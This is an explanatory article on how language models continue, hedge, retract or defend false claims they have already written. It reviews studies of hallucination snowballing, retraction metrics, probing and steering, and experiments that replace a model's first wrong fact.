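# Retracting or Flagging a False Claim After a Language Model Has Committed to It

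## What a model can do about a false claim it has already written

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, neural networks that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. These models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Once a model has written a false claim, it predicts the rest of its answer from text that includes that claim. The model can then continue as though the claim were true, add more claims to support it, mark it as doubtful, or retract it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) defines retraction as the model immediately acknowledging, without being prompted, that its answer is wrong, whether or not it then gives a correct one.

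### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, often by a weighted random draw. The model then adds that token to the text and predicts again from the longer text, a loop that Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes for engineers. The technical name for this way of writing is autoregressive generation. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability of a whole answer:

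$$P_\theta(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = P_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot P_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the answer in order, and $\theta$ denotes the model's learned weights. Each factor depends on the prompt and on all the answer text before it, whether true or false.

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Lise Meitner, a physicist born in Vienna in 1878 who later worked in Berlin for about thirty years. The model writes, "Lise Meitner was a physicist who helped to explain nuclear fission. She was born in Berlin in 1878." Just before the city name, the model might have given Berlin a probability of 50%, Vienna 45% and all other places 5%. Once Berlin is sampled, the text is identical to what it would have been if Berlin's probability had been 99%, though the model's internal activations,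 the numbers it computes at each position, may retain some trace of the near-tie.

A model has committed to a claim once it has written the claim and the rest of its answer depends on it. Suppose a model has falsely written that Lise Meitner was born in Berlin. When it reaches "She entered the University of", the word "Berlin" in the previous sentence can raise the chance of "Berlin" here too, although Meitner entered the University of Vienna. The model cannot go back and change the birthplace. Diab (2026) writes in *Reviser* that "a mistake can only be followed by more text."

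Some experimental models can change text they have already written. Diab's system writes with cursor actions, including a delete key. Diffusion language models start from a masked text and fill it in over several passes, so a later pass can in principle replace an early word, as *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains. But a model also needs to recognize which words to replace. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the usual training for diffusion models scores only the masked positions, so it doesn't directly teach them to tell which visible words are wrong.

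An ordinary language model cannot delete what it has already written, but it can write a correction next, such as "that is wrong, she was born in Vienna." The model conditions each new token on the preceding text, including the false claim. Its weights determine how likely a correction is, and training can change them.

Autoregressive generation explains why the false birthplace stays in the text the model reads, but it may not explain why the model wrote it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and traces falsehoods to two other causes. The first is that some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a model that imitates the language around them will get some wrong. The second is how tests award points. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer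 and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so a model that developers tune to do well on such tests will learn to guess.

### Five ways the biography can go

The same request can end in at least five ways.

| Outcome | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Abstention | "I don't know enough about Lise Meitner to write a reliable biography." |
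| Hedge | "She was born in 1878, probably in Berlin." |
| Retraction | "She was born in Berlin in 1878. I am not sure that birthplace is right, so please check it." |
| Correction | "She was born in Berlin in 1878. That is a mistake: she was born in Vienna." |
| Defence | "She was born in Berlin in 1878, where her father practised law, and she entered the city's university in 1901." |

In defending the claim, the model makes two new errors, since both the law practice and the university were in Vienna. Researchers call this hallucination snowballing if the model would reject each false detail when asked about it separately.

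A hedge and a retraction can use nearly the same words, but they differ in timing. A hedge expresses doubt as the model makes a claim, so the reader never sees the claim without the doubt. A retraction withdraws a claim that the model has already stated without doubt. A correction is a retraction that also supplies a replacement, which can itself be false. For example, "That is a mistake: she was born in Prague" has the form of a correction even if she was born somewhere else.

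The table doesn't cover a model that contradicts its false claim without retracting or flagging it. For example, the model might write "born in Berlin" in its second sentence and "her native Vienna" in its fifth. The later phrase is true, but the reader sees two birthplaces with no indication of which is correct.

Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusal to answer, but also counts expressions of uncertainty and conflicting conclusions. It uses "partial abstention" for replies that both decline and answer. This broad definition suits a survey of safe behaviour in general. For a false claim in mid-answer, a narrower definition works better, in which a model abstains when it declines the question, usually in its first words. Otherwise, a model that refuses to begin and a model that corrects its second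 sentence would both get credit for the same skill.

### Before, at and after the claim

In psychology, metacognition is the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, divide it into monitoring, which is judging one's own performance, and control, which is acting on that judgment. A model can do both before it answers, while it makes a claim, or afterwards, and the task is different at each stage.

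Before the answer, the model needs a forecast. It has only the question to go on and must estimate whether its answer would be correct. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, turn this into a number. They ask the model whether it can answer a question $q$ correctly and compare the probabilities of the two replies:

$$J(q) = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid q)}{P(\text{yes} \mid q) + P(\text{no} \mid q)}$$

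The forecast can be wrong in two ways. Fu and colleagues call the error an illusion when the model predicts that it can answer but gets the answer wrong, and an omission when it predicts that it cannot but would have answered correctly.

Predicting whether an answer will be correct works better for a question with one short answer than for a biography. If a biography makes ten claims and the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance that all ten are right is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A model that declined whenever it expected any error would refuse to write the biography, and the user would lose nine true claims, on average, to avoid one false one. A model that wrote it anyway would need another way to handle the false claim.

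When a model writes a claim, it needs a degree of confidence in that particular statement and has to put that confidence into words. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish two properties of good confidence judgments. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so about 75% of the claims a model makes with 75% confidence are true. Sensitivity means that true claims get higher confidence than false ones. A model that attached "probably" to every sentence of the biography might be well calibrated if three-quarters of the sentences were true, but the reader would not know which ones to check. Steyvers and Peters also distinguish the confidence a model states from the confidence researchers can read off its token probabilities. In the Meitner example, the probabilities were close to even, but the sentence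 had no hedge.

Suppose a model writes in a biography that a woman was born in Berlin, when she was born in Vienna. To correct the claim, it must treat its own sentence as open to question, recall "Vienna" while "Berlin" is in the text, and interrupt the biography to say so. A model can detect an error (monitoring) without acting on it (control). Its activations might encode that the birthplace is false while its next sentence moves on to her schooling. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) stresses that producing right answers is a separate ability too, since a model might know a great deal and have little ability to tell which of its answers are wrong.

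Abstention training teaches a model to predict which questions it would probably get wrong and decline to answer them. The training examples need not include any false claims the model has already written.

### What a model knows when asked, and what it uses while writing

A model that has written a biography saying Lise Meitner was born in Berlin may well answer "Vienna" when asked in a fresh session where she was born. Researchers use such verification questions to find out whether a model can recognise that its earlier claim was false. If it answers "Berlin" again, it probably lacks the fact and can be expected to express doubt at most. If it answers "Vienna", it had the fact in some form but still got the biography wrong.

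A model can produce a fact in one setting and miss it in another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines this difference using $g(q)$, the share of gradable responses that are correct when the model is asked question $q$ several times. A model encodes a fact if $g(q)$ exceeds one half for at least one prompt that recreates the kind of text in which the fact originally appeared. It knows the fact only if $g(q)$ exceeds one half for every question in a set that varies the wording and the direction. "Where was Meitner born?" runs in one direction, and "Which physicist, born in Vienna in 1878, helped to explain nuclear fission?" runs in the other. A model could complete an encyclopedia entry on Meitner correctly and still fail one of these questions, in which case it would encode her birthplace without knowing it.

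A verification question is also an easy setting, because it asks about only one fact and the fresh session removes the false sentence from view. An answer of "Vienna" therefore shows that the model can retrieve the fact under good conditions, but not whether the fact played any part when the model wrote its third sentence. Yang and Jia use "momentary belief" for what the model's internal state indicates during writing, as distinct from the stored knowledge that verification questions bring out. "Belief" here refers to a measurement on activations and doesn't imply that models have beliefs in the human sense.

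### Reading and altering the internal state

The measurement uses a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether the claim just written is true. To build one, researchers collect many true and false statements, record the activations at the end of each, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. They can then apply the probe just after "Berlin" to score that claim.

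A low score would be suggestive and no more. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the model's output. The information might sit in the network without affecting what the model writes next. Steering tests for that. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations and watches whether behaviour changes. One common recipe takes the average activation after correct answers, $h^+$, and the average after incorrect ones, $h^-$, and uses the difference:

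$$v = h^+ - h^-, \qquad h' = h \pm \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Subtracting $v$ just after "Berlin" moves the activations towards those that follow false answers. If the model then starts to retract the birthplace, and does so less when the researcher adds $v$, the direction has some causal influence on retraction. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone, since a variable that can be read from the activations may not affect behaviour.

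### Two ways of training

Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further to behave as an assistant. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main methods for this second stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. Training raises the probability of each response $y$ given its prompt $x$ by minimising the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function $r(x, y)$ scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

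Either method could in principle teach retraction, but each has a drawback. A fine-tuning example would need to contain the false birthplace followed by the correction, so training the model to imitate the whole example would teach it to write both. Diab faces the same problem when teaching a model to use its delete key, and solves it by leaving the wrong token out of the training loss, so that the model is trained only on the deletion and the repair.

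In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, so the errors arise on their own. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) observes that the reward usually covers a whole utterance or turn, while the training changes the probabilities of single tokens. A low score for the biography therefore doesn't single out its second sentence. The result also depends heavily on what is rewarded. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models may seldom express doubt partly because people prefer confident-sounding answers, and a reward built on those preferences could also discourage retraction.

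### Planted errors and own errors

One way to study what a model does after a false claim is to plant the claim. The experimenter writes "She was born in Berlin in 1878" into the model's own turn and lets the model continue from there. Every model then gets the same error at the same place, and the experimenter can prepare a matching version with the correct city, "Vienna", for comparison. But a planted error may be one the model would almost never make. If the model had given "Berlin" a probability of one in ten thousand, it might reject the planted claim more easily than it would its real mistakes.

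The alternative is to use errors the model makes on its own, which are the ones users encounter. These errors differ between models and cluster on questions that are hard for the model, so a low retraction rate could mean that the model lacked the knowledge to recognize its mistakes. To address this, Yang and Jia sample answers from the model and keep only the wrong ones that it contradicts when answering verification questions. They then have the model continue from the answer it gave.

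### Counting retractions

Two numbers summarise how well a model takes back its errors. Yang and Jia define them as follows:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{wrong answers retracted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{wrong answers retracted}}{\text{all answers retracted}}$$

Recall falls when the model fails to retract false claims, and precision falls when it retracts true ones. Neither depends on whether the model then gives a replacement or whether that replacement is correct. Suppose three models each give 100 answers and get 20 wrong.

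| Invented model | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 40% | 67% |
| Retracts everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | 20% |
| Retracts nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0% | undefined |

The model that retracts everything has perfect recall, but its retractions are useless because any given answer has a 20% chance of being wrong both before and after it is retracted. The reader also loses 80 true answers. An answer retracted by the selective model has a 67% chance of being wrong, up from 20%, which gives the reader good reason to check it.

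Precision also depends on how many of the test answers are wrong. If the selective model is given 200 answers, half of them wrong, and still retracts 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, it will retract 40 wrong answers and 5 right ones. Its precision rises from 67% to 89%, although the model hasn't changed. A model that retracted every answer on the same test would have a precision of 50%.

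## Asking models separately about the claims they used to defend an error

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "hallucination snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4 yes/no questions and collected the wrong answers. Then, in a new session, they asked each model about the claims it had used to support those answers. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false supporting claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Both models are now several generations old, but later work on retraction still relies on the method.

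### Three sets of 500 questions

Every question within a set has the same right answer. Zhang and colleagues chose this design so that a wrong answer would come with a specific, easily checked claim.

| Set | Example | Right answer | Expected false support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | Is 9677 a prime number? | Always yes | A factorisation |
| Senators | Did any US senator from New Hampshire attend the University of Pennsylvania? | Always no | A named senator |
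| Flights | Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from city F to city I? | Always no | A flight that is not on the list |

The primes are a random sample of those between 1,000 and 20,000. For the senators, Zhang and colleagues paired US states with well-known colleges and removed the pairs that matched a real senator. The flight questions all use the same network, with the letters that label the cities shuffled. The network has two groups of cities with no flights between them, and each question asks for a route from one group to the other.

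In the first stage, each model answered the question with no examples in the prompt, and the software always picked the most probable token. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. Whenever either model gave a wrong answer, it went on to justify that answer.

In the second stage, the researchers extracted the false claim from the justification, using ChatGPT for the primes and senators and working by hand for the flights. They then asked the same model a verification question about that claim in a new session.

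### Three false justifications

GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the equation 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685, and dividing 9677 by 13 leaves a remainder of 5, so 13 is not a factor. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 separately whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered no.

In one flight question, GPT-4 claimed that a traveller could go from F to I by way of H, K, G and B. Four of the five flights on this route exist. The fifth, from K to G, does not exist and would link two groups of cities that have no flights between them. GPT-4 rejected this flight when asked about it alone.

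For the New Hampshire question, GPT-4 named John P. Hale. In a new session, it confirmed that Hale had represented the state but gave his college as Bowdoin. GPT-4 had also mentioned Bowdoin in its original answer, so it had retrieved the true fact while writing. It then falsely added that Hale later attended Pennsylvania's law school, which supported its "Yes."

Models sometimes repeat a false claim when asked about it in a new session. GPT-4 named Willis Smith as a North Carolina senator who had attended Dartmouth, and repeated the Dartmouth claim there. Zhang and colleagues don't count such cases as snowballing, since the model may simply have the fact wrong.

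### Error rates and rejection rates

The main measure is the share of wrong answers whose support the model later rejects:

$$\text{snowball rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers whose supporting claim the model rejects in a new session}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

Zhang and colleagues published a longer version of the study in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They added Llama-2-70B-chat, a Meta model with public weights, and reran the two OpenAI models in March 2024. Each cell below shows the error rate followed by the snowball rate.

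| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | 82.0% / 96.6% | 67.8% / 36.9% | 30.6% / 68.6% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 88.4% / 94.3% | 74.8% / 92.5% | 87.0% / 74.3% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 97.4% / 97.3% | 49.6% / 86.7% | 53.0% / 97.0% |
| ChatGPT, March 2024 | 97.0% / 95.7% | 94.6% / 99.4% | 74.2% / 77.1% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76.2% / 93.4% | 98.8% / 96.8% | 52.6% / 90.1% |

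Averaged over the three datasets, ChatGPT's accuracy in 2023 was 39.87% and GPT-4's was 16.6%, although GPT-4 was generally the stronger model. Llama-2-70B-chat had the highest average snowball rate of the three models, at 94%.

ChatGPT's results varied widely around its 67% average. It rejected nearly all of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factorisations, so for most of its errors on primes, the study gives no evidence that ChatGPT could recognise the false support. A few of the published figures are inconsistent. For ChatGPT on senators in 2023, the raw count is 98 of 153, or 64%, but the published percentage is 68.6%. In the 2024 rerun, the count for the same set is 363 of 471, although ChatGPT made only 371 errors there.

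### Why an early answer could lead to false support

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to models learning to say yes or no before they explain, as people usually do. The model therefore commits to an answer before it can work it out, and then continues in a way that fits what it has already written.

The second step draws on complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. The models in the study are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, however hard the question is. But finding a route can require following one flight after another, and the number of steps grows with the size of the flight network. A model can spread these steps over many tokens if it writes out intermediate results, but if it starts with "Yes", it has to do them all while producing that one token.

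Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) that makes this precise. A transformer with limited numerical precision, producing a single token, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are roughly those that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers, however large the input, by doing many simple operations in parallel. Deciding whether two points in a network are connected is outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory. Zhang and colleagues rely on the standard conjecture that the two classes differ. Their case for primes is weaker because they note that primality testing can be in TC⁰ only if it is also in L, but don't show that it is outside L. The theorem doesn't directly apply to the questions about senators.

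The theorem also concerns how difficulty grows with size, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it applies only to inputs above some level of hardness. Their questions may be below that level. There are 2,094 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, few enough for a large model to memorise in principle, and no real route in the flight network is longer than two flights. The theorem gives a reason to expect errors on large problems, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 had to fail on these questions.

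Zhang and colleagues point to training as an explanation for the third step. A model learns to continue text that people wrote but must later continue its own text, including its mistakes, a mismatch known as exposure bias. In the 2024 version, they add that finished documents rarely show the errors and revisions of earlier drafts, so a model sees few examples of a writer correcting a mistake.

The questions also make a wrong answer hard to defend truthfully. Once a model has answered that a prime number is not prime, any factorisation it offers as support must be false. It can avoid a second false claim only by retracting the answer or leaving it unsupported. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 acknowledge its mistake and revise the answer in a few cases, but they don't give a count.

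### Step-by-step prompts, temperature and beam search

If early commitment causes the errors, delaying the answer should prevent them. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, a standard prompt for getting a model to reason before it answers. GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9%, and ChatGPT's fell from 60.1% to 9.4%. Neither model made any errors on the senator questions.

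Most of the remaining errors still snowballed. GPT-4 gave 58 wrong answers out of 1,500, and in 55 of them it relied on a claim that it rejected when asked separately. ChatGPT did the same in 123 of its 141 wrong answers. The false claim now arose within the reasoning. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights from city E when there were only two, then built its route on the invented flight. Even so, the number of snowballed answers fell sharply, from 1,086 to 55 for GPT-4.

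Step-by-step prompting was less useful in two other tests from the 2024 version. Llama-2-70B-chat's average error rate stayed at about 67%, with fewer errors on flights and senators but more on primes. Zhang and colleagues also wrote composite questions that combined three of the original problems, such as asking whether any of three numbers is not prime. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 got 70% of the composite prime questions wrong. It had missed 7.4% of the single ones, and at that rate three independent attempts would include at least one error only about 21% of the time. Its error rate on senator questions rose from zero for single questions to 60% for composite ones. Zhang and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models were again committing to answers too early.

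Changing how the software picks tokens had little effect. Temperature controls how often it picks tokens other than the most probable one. Raising it from 0 to 0.9 lowered GPT-4's average error rate from 83.4% to 81.7% and its snowball rate from 87% to 85%. Beam search keeps several candidate texts going at once and returns the most probable, so in principle it could drop a text that began with the wrong answer once the explanation became implausible. Zhang and colleagues could run it only on Llama-2-70B-chat, with ten candidates. Errors on primes fell from 50% to 35%, but errors on senators rose from 53% to 73%, and the average over the three sets did not change. They also suggested training as a remedy, including on examples where a wrong solution is followed by "Sorry, that was incorrect" and the right one.

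### A fixed default could produce the same pattern

Because every number in the primes set is prime, a model's error rate there depends heavily on its default guess. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes a separate test in which GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 primes correctly in March 2023 and only 2.4% in June. Those primes came from Zhang and colleagues' set, according to a passage from the study that a reader quoted on the newsletter AI Snake Oil (2023). *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* attributes the drop to a change in the default guess, from almost always "prime" in March to almost always "composite" in June, and explains that neither version could really tell the two apart.

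Guessing "not prime" is reasonable for a model that cannot do the calculation, since only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. But the same default would also affect the second stage, where the right reply to the verification question about a proposed factor is always "No", because no smaller number above 1 divides a prime. A model that answered "No" to every question about numbers would say that 9677 is not prime, and then that 13 does not divide 9677. It would have an error rate and a snowball rate of 100% without knowing any arithmetic.

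GPT-4's results on primes in March 2024, an error rate of 98.8% and a snowball rate of 96.8%, are close to what this imaginary model would produce, but they don't prove that GPT-4 was guessing. Zhang and colleagues report no control questions about true factors, such as whether 13 divides 9672. Those would help to settle it, because a model that always answers "No" would get them wrong.

The other two sets provide stronger evidence because the wrong first answer is "Yes" and the model has to answer "No" to reject the claim supporting it, so a default toward one answer cannot explain both. In the Hale example, GPT-4 also answered "Yes" to one verification question and "No" to the other, and it supplied the correct college.

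### From recognising a claim to knowing better while writing

In a presentation of the study at ICML, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the high recognition rates show that the models have the knowledge to realise that the claim is incorrect. The rates plausibly show this for the supporting claim, but not for the original answer. A model that knows that 13 does not divide 9677 has ruled out one possible prime factor. To establish by trial division that 9677 is prime, it would have to rule out all 25 primes below 100. GPT-4 could therefore have recognised that its equation was false without knowing that its "No" was also false.

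Even if a model rejects the supporting claim in a new session, it may not have been using that knowledge when it wrote the explanation. Yang and Jia found that what a model's activations indicate about an answer during writing often differs from its replies to separate factual questions.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for signs that models knew the right answer at the moment they committed to a wrong one. They gave trivia questions to nine Qwen and Llama chat models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, and measured how much probability each model put on tokens that could begin the right answer. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, that probability was at least 20%, and the share was higher in larger models. However, in about four-fifths of these cases the model wrote a token that fit the right answer but continued with a wrong one, for example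 writing "Adam Levine" where the answer was Adam Smith. Probability on "Adam" is weak evidence that the model was close to writing "Adam Smith". The evidence is clearer when the model put at least 20% on such tokens but began a different answer, which happened in 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

These results concern the first false claim, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested the claims that came after it. Their study also didn't vary the first answer while keeping the question the same, so it cannot show directly that the first error caused the later ones. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) ran such an experiment on obscure facts in *From Architecture to Output*. Replacing the first answer with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much as replacing it with the correct one.

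### Reruns and later tests

The March 2024 rerun is a partial replication by the original team. ChatGPT's average error rate rose from 60% to 89%, and GPT-4's fell from 83% to 76%. Both models' snowball rates were above 90%. The shifts in error rates fit the idea that the models' default guesses changed between versions.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, used all three sets in a wider test of 14 models from 2023 and 2024. They told the models to answer yes or no first, which forces the early commitment that Zhang and colleagues had observed. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer 86% of the time and Llama-3-70B 87%. RedPajama 3B, a small model that did poorly on most of the other tasks, had the lowest error rate, 39%. This is another reason to doubt that error rates on one-sided questions measure ability. Ravichander and colleagues did not ask verification questions, but they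 searched for the senators' real colleges in C4, a large collection of web text that they treated as a likely source of the Llama models' training data. The correct college was often there, so missing training data probably doesn't explain most of those errors.

*SCE* (2025) also reuses the prime-number and senator questions, but with wrong answers written by the researchers, so it doesn't test whether models make and defend these errors. No one appears to have published a rerun of both stages on models from 2025 or 2026. Many of these models reason at length before they answer. Judging by the step-by-step results, they would probably make few errors on the original questions, and researchers would need harder questions to test whether their remaining errors still snowball.

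In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had newer models, from the Qwen3 family, write long answers to open-ended questions, then used Claude with web search to check each claim. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71, although the larger model made fewer errors overall. The effect remained when Chakrabarti included only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which reduces the influence of topics that are hard throughout. But Chakrabarti did not ask the models about their false claims separately, so some of these runs of errors may come from facts that the models never knew.

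## What a first error does to the rest of the answer

False claims that follow one another in an answer may share a cause, such as a topic the model knows little about. Sadi and colleagues tested whether the first one causes the others by changing the first wrong fact in an answer and having the model write the rest again.

### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi and colleagues drew 200 questions at random from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, many of them obscure. Three models answered every question: GPT-OSS-120B, ALLaM-2-7B and Qwen3.6-27B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. In 128 of the 600 answers, the model stated a wrong fact and then made at least one more claim that built on it. The researchers removed 17 of these because the model had hedged or refused instead of committing to a single wrong fact. Of the remaining 111 answers, 72 came from ALLaM-2-7B,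 the smallest model.

One question was who developed Japan's first arc lamp. GPT-OSS-120B named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and a city where the demonstration took place. The researchers cut the answer off just before the name, inserted either the correct name, Ichisuke Fujioka, or a different plausible but wrong one, Shoichi Tanaka, and let the model continue. They also asked the question again without showing the model an earlier answer. Two annotators, who didn't know which version they were reading, counted the later claims that the reference material contradicted or did not support.

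With the correct fact inserted, the share of answers with at least one later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of later errors fell from 1.70 to 0.75. The median continuation was 28 words long, against 29 in the original answers, so the drop didn't come from writing less. But inserting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. In the 97 cases where the model continued from both inserted facts without refusing, 45.4% of answers had a later error after the correct fact and 39.2% after the wrong one, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.38).

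This comparison distinguishes between two explanations of snowballing. The first is suppressed knowledge, in which the model has learned that Fujioka built the lamp but, after writing another name, continues with claims that fit that name. If so, inserting "Fujioka" should help more than inserting "Tanaka", and the model should answer "Fujioka" when asked the question on its own. Neither prediction held, and the models correctly answered only 2 of the 111 questions when asked them on their own. The second explanation is commitment alone, in which later claims depend on whichever name is in the text, so changing the name changes those claims whether or not the new name is correct.

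Obscure questions, however, are the least likely to reveal suppressed knowledge, because a model cannot suppress a fact it never learned. Zhang and colleagues' models, by contrast, could reject most of their own false supporting claims. Sadi and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with questions that each model answers correctly in isolation. If the correct fact then worked better than a wrong one, that would be evidence that the first error had kept the model from using a fact it had learned.

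The size of the fall from 92.5% is also hard to interpret, because the sample included original answers only if the model had built on its error, and the rewritten answers weren't selected this way. Suppose a model adds an invented detail to a random half of its answers, whatever name comes first. If researchers collect only the answers with an invented detail and have the model rewrite them, the share with such a detail will fall from 100% to about 50%, even though the name has no effect. A useful control would keep the original wrong name and have the model rewrite the text after it. That requires some randomness in how the software picks tokens, but Sadi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, at which a model essentially repeats itself. They acknowledge that some of the later errors may have been independent inventions that a new opening happens to make less common.

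None of the 111 original answers contained a correction, but the selection rules made corrections less likely to appear in the sample. A model that retracted the wrong name in its next sentence would probably not have built a claim on it, so its answer would not have qualified. The researchers had also removed hedged answers. The result therefore describes models that had already started to elaborate on an error, and doesn't estimate how often models retract errors in general.

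### One false sentence and a long history of errors

An experiment on GPT-4o avoided this selection problem by including answers whether or not they went wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had the model write biographies of people from a list of 183. They then made the first sentence false and let GPT-4o continue from both versions. For Harrison Ford, they changed the birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The accuracy of the second sentence was 92.0% after the original opening and 91.5% after the altered one. Across all the sentences after the first, accuracy was 90.8% and 91.2%, respectively.

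As in the arc lamp experiment, whether the first fact was true made little difference to the accuracy of the later ones. But a birth date is a weak test of whether models build on their errors, because little else in an actor's biography depends on it. An error of one year might change only his age when he got his first role, whereas naming the wrong inventor can lead a model to give the wrong employer and city too.

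Many errors together can have a larger effect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers wrote false totals into the model's earlier turns. They scored each new turn on whether the model had added correctly to the previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the new turn wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of false totals in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed the effect too.

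Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing a pattern. Models are trained to produce the most likely continuation, and after a long series of wrong answers, that may be another wrong answer. One false sentence in a biography provides much less of a pattern to follow. Telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from their context reduced it. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have the running-total problem, even when every earlier total was false, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that a wrong draft could still lower a model's accuracy on arithmetic puzzles after the model had correctly judged the draft wrong.

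A model's architecture can also affect how readily it repeats a false statement in its context. Sadi and colleagues compared Pythia models, which use attention to draw on earlier tokens, with Mamba models, which compress earlier text into a running internal state. Both families were trained on the same data. Each prompt contained a text with one false line, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney." At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood on 650 of 666 items and Mamba on 566. At 1.4 billion, Pythia repeated it on 648 and Mamba on 186. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the text, so they were following instructions when they repeated the false line. The line was also part of the input, not the model's own earlier output.

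### How false claims cluster in long answers

Chakrabarti looked at long answers as the models wrote them and found that unsupported claims cluster more strongly in larger models. The underlying rates, which come from answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, are more informative than the ratios between them (1.08 to 1.71).

| Qwen3 model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
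|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

If each claim by the model with 8 billion parameters were affected only by the previous one, the long-run share of unsupported claims would be $0.29 / (0.29 + 0.50)$, or about 37%. An unsupported claim would have an even chance of being followed by another, so such claims would come in runs of two on average. If the same 37% were scattered independently through the answer, the average run would be 1.6 claims long, so the errors cluster only modestly.

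In models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, an unsupported claim is about 20 percentage points more likely just after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio between the two rates keeps rising with model size, mainly because errors after a supported claim become rarer. The 8-billion-parameter model makes an unsupported claim 50% of the time just after another one, which is less often than the smallest model does after a supported one (74%).

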